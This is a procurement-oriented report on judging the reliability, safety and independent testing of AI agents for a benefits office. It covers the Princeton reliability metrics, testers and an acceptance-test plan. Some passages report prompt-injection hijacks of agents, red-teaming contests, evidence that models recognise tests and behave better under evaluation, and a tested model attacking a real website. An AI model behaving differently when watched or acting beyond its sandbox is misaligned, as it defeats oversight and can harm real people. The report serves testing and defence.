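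The office could catch many of the erratic agent's errors by having it draft each decision three times and acting only if all three drafts agree. If its errors were independent, the agent would settle 73% of cases correctly, pass 27% to caseworkers, and be wrong all three times in only 0.1%. Repeating the drafts would triple the running cost, and it would catch none of the steady agent's errors.

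### How the Princeton study measures reliability

Real agents fall somewhere between these two. To find out where, Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and divided an agent's reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way each time. Robustness is whether it still works well when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence predicts its success. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often and how badly it breaks rules while doing legitimate work.

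They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA tasks they used require an agent to find a short factual answer by browsing the web, reading files or running code. They also used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the testers turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's output, so the remaining variation came from other sources, such as tiny differences in computation. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real messages. In a separate test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of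 the run for broken rules.

These tests produce twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table includes the airline scores of two OpenAI models, from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 60.3% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 79.5%.

| Dimension | Metric | How the score works | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
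| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How similar the types of action are from run to run | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Consistency | Resources | How stable cost, time and tool use are | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with tool faults ÷ normal success rate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
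| Robustness | Environment | Success rate with changed data formats ÷ normal rate | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Success rate with paraphrased requests ÷ normal rate | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and actual success | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success got a higher confidence rating than a failure | 0.57 | 0.72 |
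| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average squared gap between confidence and outcome | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs in which the agent broke no rule | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity in runs that broke a rule | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

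An overall reliability score can mislead a buyer. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the March 2024 model a reliability score of 0.70, although it succeeded in only 20.5% of its runs and broke a rule in 64% of them. It scored well on consistency because it usually failed the same tasks, and well on robustness because changed conditions couldn't reduce its already low success rate by much. The office should never accept a reliability score without the success rate beside it.

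### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents became much more accurate over two years but only slightly more reliable. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average success on the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The contrast is partly a result of the scale. The weakest agent scores 0.69, so no agent can score more than 0.31 above it, and the best agent has achieved over half of that possible improvement. The individual metrics are more useful to a buyer than the overall trend.

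GPT-5.5's airline scores correspond to three runs of each task, rather than the five in the paper. Its results were mixed on five of the 26 tasks, so it solved either 18 or 19 of the 26 in all three runs. That gives a pass^3 of 69% or 73%, compared with its average of 79.5%. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt a task. The most capable model on offer therefore won't necessarily be the most consistent.

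Agents were also more consistent from run to run in which actions they chose than in the order they took them. The order could matter a great deal to the benefits office, because an agent that edits a record before checking the claimant's identity may have exposed the file to a stranger.

Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal success rate when tools failed. Paraphrased requests lowered success rates more, with agents keeping between 76% and 96%. GPT-5.2's airline score of 0.87 means its success rate fell from about 60% to 53% when customers wrote less tidily. Claimants typing on their phones will probably write like those customers, so a test that uses only well-written requests would overstate how well such an agent would serve them.

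If an office let an agent handle the cases it was confident about and sent only the rest to caseworkers, the office would miss many errors. This approach requires good discrimination, which is the ability to tell the cases the agent will get right from those it will get wrong. Across both benchmarks, the agents' discrimination scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Their calibration has improved more than their discrimination, so recent agents are better at estimating how often they will succeed than at identifying the cases they will get wrong.

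Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in τ-bench across all the models, though the newest models broke fewer rules overall. This is the most relevant finding for the benefits office because refunding money is the action it most needs to get right.

An agent can break a rule and still pass the task. If it skips the identity check but the caller is the account holder, the final record can be correct and the run will count as a success on τ-bench. But the next caller might be an impostor. The office should ask vendors to check the agent's steps as well as the final record, and to report violations even in runs that succeeded.

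Dangerous actions can also vary from run to run while the average stays steady. In Adelante's *gemini-3.1-pro*, a small test of a customer-support agent, 24 cases required a person, and the agent passed all of them to staff in both runs. But it also took three unsafe actions, each in only one of the runs. A tester who ran the cases only once could have missed some or all of them.

### Rare disasters and frequent nuisances

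Rabanser and colleagues combine frequency and severity in one safety score:

*Safety* = 1 − *P*(violation) × expected severity of a violation

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.0. If an agent commits several violations in one run, only the most severe one counts.

Two agents can have the same average safety score even though a benefits office would not consider them equally safe. Suppose one breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with severity 1.0, so its score is 1 − 0.01 × 1.0, or 0.99. The other breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, always with severity 0.25, and also scores 0.99. In a year of 50,000 cases, the first agent might send 500 payments to the wrong people, while the second might put 2,000 letters in the wrong folder.

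The study itself contains less extreme examples. In an earlier set of results, Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, two agents both scored 0.93, but one broke rules in 14% of its runs with an average severity of 0.50, and the other in 12% with an average severity of 0.60.

Vendors should therefore report frequency and severity separately, but even an average severity can mislead. Suppose an agent commits ten low-severity violations and one high-severity violation in 1,000 tasks, for an average severity of 0.32. If the vendor fixes all ten minor faults, the average rises to 1.0, making the improved agent look more dangerous. Counting the violations at each severity level avoids this problem.

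The weights also reflect judgements that a buyer may not share. GPT-4o rated each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions placed the exposure of personal information between 6 and 8 and called it high severity. But the formula treats everything up to 8 as medium or low, so sending a stranger's details to a customer would normally count as only 0.5. The benefits office should define the levels itself, according to what happens to claimants:

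| Severity | Examples for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Low | A spelling mistake in a letter, or a case passed to staff unnecessarily |
| Medium | A refund delayed by a week, or a wrong amount that staff correct before the claimant needs the money |
| High | A payment to the wrong person, the loss of a benefit, or disclosure of a claimant's file |

### Will better models make these measures unnecessary?

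Separate reliability measures are useful while agents still make mistakes, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that these measures would be redundant for an agent that is always right, since it would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that current models are far from that on realistic work.

The objection is partly right about consistency. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^5 of 59%, a gap of 31 points. At 99%, pass^5 is 95% and the gap is only four points. For easy work that the best agents almost always get right, repeated runs will therefore add less and less information beyond what the average gives.

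An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail 500 times in a year of 50,000 cases. The average doesn't show whether those failures were spelling mistakes or missing payments, or who was affected, and the office would need to know both. If all 500 failures involved a group that makes up 2% of cases, the agent would fail that group half the time.

The study's limits are a better reason for caution. It covers two benchmarks, neither about benefits, and uses only one scaffold for each. An AI model judged the violations, and it can make mistakes. Turning off the deliberate variation in output may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The testers didn't attack the agents, so the results don't measure how well they resist prompt injection. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, so the study leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

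The researchers also had to correct faults in the study, and they published the changes. Readers noticed that an early version of the consistency formula gave a zero to every task with mixed results. With five runs, the erratic agent would have scored about 0.59 under the old formula and 0.71 under the new one. When the researchers audited their GAIA setup, they found that agents could get the correct answers from a file on the test computer or from copies of the benchmark online. If a vendor reports only a consistency score, without its formula and test records, nobody else can check for such mistakes.

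Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have revealed the weaknesses of Replit's agent, Operator and New York's chatbot before release. They are arguing in hindsight and didn't test those products. Their argument is most convincing for New York's chatbot, because the city's auditors found its inconsistency just by asking the same questions again.

### Breaking results down by type of case

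The benefits office can authorize each job separately, so it needs to know how well an agent does each one. It might let the agent change addresses but not issue refunds. In the Princeton study, results for one kind of work often did not predict results for another well. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's consistency was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

Agents also succeeded less often on the harder tasks in GAIA, which has three difficulty levels. Their costs were less predictable on those tasks, because Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions. A vendor that quotes an average cost per case may have tested its agent mostly on easy cases.

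Averages can even put two bidders in the wrong order. Suppose each tests its agent on 1,000 cases, but with a different mix:

| Type of case | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 760 of 800 correct (95%) | 196 of 200 correct (98%) |
| Refunds | 140 of 200 correct (70%) | 640 of 800 correct (80%) |
| All cases | 900 of 1,000 correct (90%) | 836 of 1,000 correct (84%) |

Bidder B's agent is better at both jobs, but it has the lower average because most of its test cases were refunds. The office can correct for this by weighting the success rate for each job by that job's share of the office's own cases, which it couldn't do from the averages alone. If 60% of its cases are address changes and 40% are refunds, it should expect a success rate of 85% from Bidder A's agent and 91% from Bidder B's.

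### Breaking results down by language and user group

The Princeton study doesn't report results by language or user group, and its definition of reliability deliberately excludes fairness. A vendor could therefore supply all twelve metrics without showing whether its agent works for claimants who write in Spanish.

Suppose an agent is tested on 1,000 cases and gets 828 of the 900 English cases right (92%) and 72 of the 100 Spanish cases right (72%). Its average is 90%, but the error rate is 28% for Spanish-speaking claimants and 8% for everyone else. In a year of 50,000 cases with the same mix, 5,000 would be in Spanish, and the agent would get about 1,400 of them wrong.

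The type of error also matters. If the agent passes most of the difficult Spanish cases to a bilingual caseworker, claimants may only have to wait longer, but some will lose money if it wrongly refuses their refunds. The office should therefore ask for the count of each type of error in each language, as well as the success rates.

Language is only one of the groupings worth checking. The office might also compare claimants who upload photographs with those who fill in forms, or claimants who apply for themselves with those who rely on a relative. Names can cause trouble if the record system expects one given name and one surname.

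A gap between groups doesn't prove that the agent handles one of them badly, since Spanish-speaking claimants, for example, might have more complicated cases. The vendor can test for this with matched pairs, in which a bilingual caseworker writes the same request in English and Spanish and the rest of the case stays the same. If the agent succeeds more often in English, language is the likely cause. Matched pairs also let a tester vary a claimant's name or way of writing without collecting sensitive information about real people.

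Matched pairs can't replace real cases, because a careful translation may be much clearer than an ordinary letter. The office should ask for both, and a large gap in either is a reason to keep the affected cases with caseworkers until the vendor fixes the problem.

### When the groups are too small

Breaking results down leaves fewer cases in each group, so chance affects each group's score more. With 72 of 100 Spanish cases correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 81%, still well below the 92% for English. With seven of ten correct, it would run from 40% to 89%, and the office would learn very little about the agent's accuracy in Spanish.

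In the Princeton scores, GPT-5.5 is much more accurate than GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks but slightly less compliant, at 0.94 compared with 0.95. GPT-5.5 broke rules in five of 78 runs and GPT-5.2 in four. This one-run difference gives a buyer no good reason to think that the newer model breaks more rules.

Combining breakdowns makes the groups smaller still. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures success across repeated runs, changes to the request and increasing levels of tool faults, all at once. This is realistic, because a claimant may write a confusing message when the record system is slow. But five types of case, four languages and three operating conditions make 60 combinations, so a test of 600 cases would have an average of ten in each.

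The office can deal with this by asking for fewer breakdowns and more cases in the ones that matter. If only 2% of its claimants write in Vietnamese, a random sample of 500 cases would include about ten cases in Vietnamese. Repeating those ten would not be a substitute for testing more, but the vendor could test 100 different Vietnamese cases, report the results separately and give them a weight of 2% in the average.

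Every figure should come with the number of cases it is based on. If there are too few cases to support a conclusion, the vendor should mark the result as unknown rather than merge it into a larger group with a better score. The office should also be careful about publishing results for very small groups, since a table showing one failed disability claim in a small district might identify the claimant.

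### Chosen slices and other ways to game the results

A vendor that chooses its own breakdowns can choose flattering ones. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every case, and the vendor divides 1,000 test cases into 20 non-overlapping slices of 50, by language, age, district and so on. The agent has about a 63% chance of scoring 90% or more in at least one slice. The vendor could truthfully advertise that slice and leave out the other 19. Chance can also make the agent look worse than it is in a slice, so the office should confirm a surprising result on new cases before it rejects a bidder.

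Some metrics are also easy to manipulate, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that refuses every refund is perfectly consistent and never pays the wrong amount. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time in both normal and difficult conditions has a robustness score of 1.00, while one that drops from 95% to 90% scores 0.95. The office would much rather have the second agent, but it can tell which is better only if the vendor reports the success rates in both conditions as well as the ratio.

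The office can prevent most of this by setting the slices in the solicitation, before any bidder knows its results. Every bidder would then have to fill in the same table, including the cells that make its agent look bad. Setting the slices in advance is also consistent with the rules on equal treatment.

Announcing the test categories lets vendors prepare for them. If a vendor responds by improving its agent's handling of Spanish refund claims, claimants benefit. Preparation becomes a problem only if the vendor knows the test cases themselves, so the office should publish the categories and keep the cases secret.

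Breaking results down by fixed categories can also miss a weakness nobody expected. An agent might do well in every language and on every type of case but fail whenever a claimant has moved house twice in a year. The office should therefore ask for the result of every attempt, with personal details removed, so its staff can look for other patterns.

For the benefits office, the solicitation could require each bidder to report:

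- the number of attempts that succeeded, failed or went to a caseworker, for each type of case and each of the office's main languages;
- the average success rate and pass^5 for each type of case, from five attempts at every task;
- the success rate with ordinary requests, with paraphrased requests and with tool faults;
- the number of violations at each level of severity, using the office's definitions, including violations in runs that otherwise succeeded;
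- the result of every attempt, with reasons for any that the bidder left out of the totals.

A bidder could add other breakdowns, but the office would give no credit for them. A bidder with no results for Spanish would have to write "not tested" in that cell, and the office would not let its agent handle Spanish cases until someone had tested it on them.

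## What does a third-party test add, and who can run one?

A third-party test can reveal faults that a vendor missed or left out of its bid. But the benefits office probably can't get a ready-made one. The best-known outside testers examine leading AI models for security flaws and dangerous abilities, and don't check whether an agent pays the right claimant. The office would have to commission a test of its bidders' agents or share one with other cities.

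### Four questions about independence

Vendors use the word "independent" for very different arrangements. The office can compare them by asking who paid for the test, who chose the test cases, what access the tester had and who could publish the results.

A tester that takes a vendor's money has the same conflict of interest as AIUC-1's auditors. The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that testing bodies should not depend on a single funder or give AI companies board seats. The office can avoid much of the conflict by paying the tester itself.

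A vendor that chooses the test cases can leave out harder ones, such as refunds or letters in Spanish, and even an honest tester will then report a good result on an easy test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of the companies developing the most advanced models set their own measures and criteria, not just check the ones a company has picked.

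A tester with only an ordinary customer account can count an agent's errors but may be unable to explain them. One who can also read the agent's instructions, permissions and logs is less likely to miss a serious fault or report a harmless one as serious.

If a vendor can block publication, buyers will see only the good reports. METR, a US nonprofit that tests advanced models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required review and approval of the text. Readers can't rule out that OpenAI changed the findings, though the requirement doesn't show that it did. The office's tester should be free to publish how often each agent failed, but not details that would help an attacker. The report should also state what the test was for and which conditions of use it covers, as the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators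 share?* recommends.

### What outsiders have found

The best-documented gap between a vendor's figures and an outsider's comes from medicine. Epic, which makes software for patient records, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model's scores against the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

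Epic had reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for how well its model distinguished patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. With the alarm set at a risk score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, but only 843 involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or about two-thirds.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model to their own patients. But in 2022, according to the health news site STAT, Epic overhauled the model, advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it, and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic's original figures may have been accurate for its own data and definition, but they were little help to a hospital with different patients.

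The Michigan researchers worked for a health system that used Epic's software, so theirs was strictly a customer's test, not a third-party one. But they were independent of Epic in the ways that mattered most, because they chose the method, had the full patient records and could publish their results. Publishing let hundreds of other hospitals learn from one hospital's data. The case covers a single health system and a model that only raised alarms, so it doesn't show how far off agent vendors' figures are.

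In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government testing body, had early access to ChatGPT agent and then attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center found two new security flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in.

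The testers at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. Because the flaws were new, a buyer who studied OpenAI's system card on the day of release would not have learned about them.

A security specialist looking only at the software might have dismissed the flaws, and someone testing only the model would not have found them. A tester who tried the finished attack once would have had an even chance of seeing nothing wrong, while five independent tries would have exposed the problem 97% of the time.

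The center also worked with the security company Gray Swan, its British counterpart and several AI developers on a public contest. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks worked far more often on some models than on others, and the more capable models weren't always safer, so a good score for completing tasks can't replace a security test.

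*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which attacks that beat the toughest models also tended to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A tester on a city's budget could therefore start with attacks that have already defeated a strong model. The contest was more a joint project than an outside audit, since the paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

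### Who tests agents now?

CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its institutional position is weaker than its technical record suggests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

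The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. Some of its other work still appears. In October the company Scale published a benchmark, through a partnership with the center, to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But a chemistry benchmark doesn't help a city buying a benefits agent, which would need the test reports the government no longer releases.

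The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has had unusually deep access to developers' systems. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of safeguards against biological misuse to test, and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor users. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. But the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes these collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. A small company selling benefits software has no such arrangement, and the institute doesn't offer a public service that would test its product.

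METR studies how well models complete long tasks alone and whether they could speed up AI research. According to a short profile, *METR*, the organization accepts model access and computing power from developers but no payment. METR's results can help the office judge what a model can do, though they won't include an error rate for address changes.

That leaves commercial firms. Gray Swan and Irregular test security, Artificial Analysis compares models on benchmarks, and AIUC attacks a specific agent as part of certifying it. Any of them might work for a city, but the office would probably have to supply the expertise in benefits.

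| Tester | Who pays? | Who chooses the tests? | What access? | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | US taxpayers | The center, by agreement with the developer | Early access to some products | The center, but it has stopped publishing reports on particular systems |
| UK AISI | UK taxpayers | The institute, by agreement with the developer | Sometimes includes unreleased safeguards | The institute and the developer |
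| METR | Donors, with access and computing power from developers | METR | Early access to some models | METR, sometimes after the developer's review |
| Firm hired by a vendor | The vendor | Usually the vendor and the firm | Whatever the vendor allows | Usually the vendor |
| Firm hired by the office | The office | The firm, with advice from caseworkers | Whatever the solicitation requires | The office and the firm, within records and privacy law |

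Standards could eventually make these testers' results easier to compare. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) aims to support industry standards, shared protocols and research on agent security, including evaluations that help customers compare products. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) is part of a related series on how systems should identify and authorize agents. If each agent has its own identity, an auditor can tell from a log whether the agent or a caseworker changed a record.

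NIST invited procurement staff to comment on a draft guide to running benchmarks on models and agents (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In July 2026 it also launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). An office that receives photographed letters might find those results useful.

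All of this is voluntary or aimed at models rather than agents, and none of it sets a pass mark for a benefits agent. The Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide for evaluators, excludes agent tests because reliability, scaffolds and test environment design raise further methodological problems. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August 2026, but had not released it publicly when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

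### Why an independent test can still mislead

An outside report covers one version of an agent in one configuration. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. The contract can require the vendor to announce changes, but the office can also make a report obsolete by changing the agent's settings. If a tester approved an agent with a $100 refund limit, the result wouldn't cover the same agent after the office raised the limit to $500.

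The tested configuration may also deliberately differ from the product. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside cyber-security tests run with weakened safeguards to measure the model's underlying capabilities. A government worried about hackers needs those results, but the benefits office needs to know how the agent behaves with its safeguards on. It should look for a description of the test settings before it reads the results.

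Testers who take no money from a vendor can still depend on that vendor for access. The government institutes test unreleased products under voluntary agreements, so a developer could stop inviting a tester that embarrasses it. A public buyer has more leverage because it can make access for its chosen tester a condition of bidding.

Independence also doesn't fix a badly designed test, as TAIRC points out. An outside laboratory that doesn't know benefits law might mark a refund correct because the amount matched the claim, even though the claimant wasn't eligible. Few people understand benefits rules, AI agents and computer security well enough to test all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract the parts they can't do. The office could also lend caseworkers to write the answer key.

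A harder problem is that models can often recognize a test and may behave differently during it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported the same year that models misbehaved less when their written reasoning mentioned a test. Those models are now old, but there is no obvious reason more capable ones would be worse at recognizing a test.

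Whether the agent can tell it is being tested may matter little for most clerical errors, since an agent that can't read a smudged date won't read it any better in a test. It matters more for rule-breaking, such as skipping an identity check to finish faster. The tester should therefore use realistic letters, the office's normal interface and an ordinary mix of cases, with no files labelled as tests. The office should also expect live results to be somewhat worse than those in the test report, and compare the two.

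Realistic tests can cause real harm. In 2026 an OpenAI model being tested by Irregular attacked a real website as though it were part of the simulation, because the testers had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet, according to OpenAI. If a tester connected a benefits agent to the live payment system, the agent could send out real money. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents to monitor for unexpected activity, be able to shut it down, and check that the agent is contained before resuming. The advice is voluntary, but the office could require its tester by contract to follow it.

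### Could accreditation identify good testers?

A procurement official can't easily tell a good AI tester from a bad one. Accreditation would move that judgement to a body with more expertise. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialties, overseen by a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's status. They base the proposal on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between audit firms and the companies they audit.

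The proposal also grades audits on four levels, by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. Level 2 requires more confidential information and less trust in the company's word. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception, but Brundage and colleagues accept that levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

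The grades would help a buyer even without the rest of the scheme, because they would stop a vendor from presenting a light review as a deep one. But the proposal is aimed at companies that develop the most advanced models, not at firms that build benefits agents on rented ones. People from METR, Apollo Research and AIUC helped write it, and these organizations test or certify AI and could gain if governments required audits. An independent scheme is still only a proposal, so a city that demanded an accredited tester today might find nobody to hire.

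For now, the office could ask would-be testers for a past report on an agent, a list of their AI company clients, and the names of the people who would do the work. A tester that can't show a report in which a client's product failed deserves some suspicion.

### Should every bidder have to pay for a test?

The argument for compulsory testing is that vendors with poor agents won't volunteer. If testing is optional, a vendor that skips it can also charge less. The Frontier Model Forum, the big developers' industry body, sees outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and supplement the developer's own expertise. But the Forum's members use them "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company.

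However, the cost of testing is harder on small companies. If a thorough test costs $60,000 and every city demands its own, a small company that wins one competition in four would spend $240,000 on tests for each contract it wins, which is more than a year's fees on a $200,000 contract. A large company could afford that, but a small one might stop bidding, leaving cities with fewer choices and possibly a worse agent.

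The cost of outside tests to small vendors is a good reason to change who pays and when, but a weak reason to skip the test. The procurement office could shortlist bidders by cheaper means, then pay for outside tests of the two finalists, using the same tester and cases for both. A small vendor would then risk only its staff's time. Because the office would be paying, the tester would also answer to it.

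The office could save more by narrowing the test. France's evaluation institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first identify which results would affect a decision, according to UK AISI. If a person will approve every change of bank account whatever the test shows, the office doesn't need an outside firm to measure how well the agent makes those changes alone. Even so, two $60,000 tests would be a lot for one city to spend on a $200,000 contract.

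### One report for many buyers

The obvious remedy is for agencies to share assessments. US federal agencies already do this for cloud security through FedRAMP, a programme that began in 2011. A cloud company hires an approved assessor, who checks its service against a standard set of security controls. Once the service is authorized, other agencies can reuse the assessment. Since 2022 the law has required them to presume it is adequate, though each agency still decides whether to accept the risk for its own use. A nonprofit called GovRAMP runs a similar programme for state and local governments.

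FedRAMP shows that reuse can work, but authorization can take many months and cost a company hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the saving for agencies came with a barrier to small vendors. The company also usually picks and pays its assessor, which is the conflict of interest the benefits office would want to avoid. As TAIRC notes, a security authorization is not evidence that a model is accurate or fair.

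Test reports are also harder to share for agents than for data centres. A data centre's locks protect every customer in much the same way, but an agent's accuracy depends on each customer's rules, records and permissions. A shared report could reasonably cover resistance to prompt injection, compliance with access limits, behaviour when tools fail, and performance on a common set of invented claims in several languages. Each city would still have to test the agent with its own rules and record system. Offices in the same state may apply many of the same benefit rules, so they could share more than offices in different states.

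Federal agencies have begun to pool some of this work. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs USAi, which it describes as a platform where agencies can try models before making procurement decisions. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes an agreement under which CAISI would help develop methods for testing AI before deployment and tools for measuring it afterwards. MeriTalk reports that CAISI's role also includes choosing benchmarks and interpreting the results.

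USAi serves federal agencies and mostly offers general tools such as chat and document summaries, so it wouldn't give the city a report on a refund agent. Agencies also share less than they could. In 2026 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that four large agencies systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases for others to use, and all four agreed.

Cities could start smaller by sharing tests. If ten benefits offices split the cost of two $60,000 tests, each would pay $12,000. Their contract with the tester should let every office read the full results and rely on them, because testing firms often limit a report's use to the client that ordered it. The report should list the agent's version, tools and permissions, and carry an expiry date. Before reusing the report, an office would check that list against the product it was being offered.

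Sharing also spreads mistakes. If the common answer key is wrong about a rule, ten cities could buy the same faulty agent. And the more often a tester uses the same cases, the more likely they are to leak. The offices should therefore replace some cases each year, check that the new ones aren't harder, and then compare an agent's scores on the old and new cases. If an agent does much better on the old cases, its vendor may well have seen them.

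## What should the buyer test for itself before accepting the agent?

The benefits office should test the agent in the five stages below, using the office's own cases, systems and staff, and let it handle real money only at the end. A serious error means a payment to the wrong person, the loss of a benefit or the disclosure of a claimant's file.

| Stage | What the office runs | Pass mark | Stop if |
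|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 475 refunds and 475 record changes with known answers | At most one serious error in each set, and no more minor errors than staff make | The agent makes a second serious error in either set |
| Copy of the real systems | 100 cases with faults and forbidden requests, and ten stop drills | The system blocks every forbidden action, and every stop works within a minute | A forbidden action goes through, or a record changes without a log entry |
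| Hostile inputs | 500 attempts with hidden instructions, then three days of free attack | No attack succeeds, and the agent still does its normal work | An attack causes a payment, a change of bank account or a disclosure |
| Proposals only | 3,000 live cases in which staff take every action, plus 60 planted errors | At most one serious error by the agent, and staff catch at least 54 planted errors | The agent makes a second serious error, or staff miss a seventh planted one |
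| Limited live authority | 3,000 refunds of up to $50, at most 50 a day, all checked the next day | At most one serious error | Any serious error pauses the agent, and a second ends the trial |

The numbers are suggestions, and an office should tighten them where an error would do more harm. All finalists would take the past-case test and a short version of the attack test before award. The winner would then take all five stages as its acceptance test, because the vendor finishes connecting the agent only after award. If the agent failed a stage, the vendor would get one chance to fix it and repeat the stage on new cases. After a second failure, the office would reject the agent.

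### Past cases with known answers

The office starts with a random sample of recently closed cases and removes the personal details. It then works out the right answers instead of reusing the original decisions, because staff make mistakes and rules change. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, wrote 770 multiple-choice questions about California's food benefits, based partly on errors that auditors had found in real cases. Two experts independently confirmed each answer. The office could likewise have two caseworkers decide each case separately and a supervisor settle any disagreement. This also gives the office an estimate of the staff error rate, which it needs to set its pass mark.

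A random sample will contain few difficult disputes, so the office should add some from appeals. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses California records that contain the agency's reason for a decision, the claimant's objection and the final ruling. The office should score appealed cases separately because they are harder than its usual work.

The cases are hard to keep secret when the agent runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor may be able to see each case as the agent handles it. The office should therefore test all the finalists within the same few days, forbid vendors to keep the cases, and save a fresh set for the acceptance test.

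### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases. Its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound.

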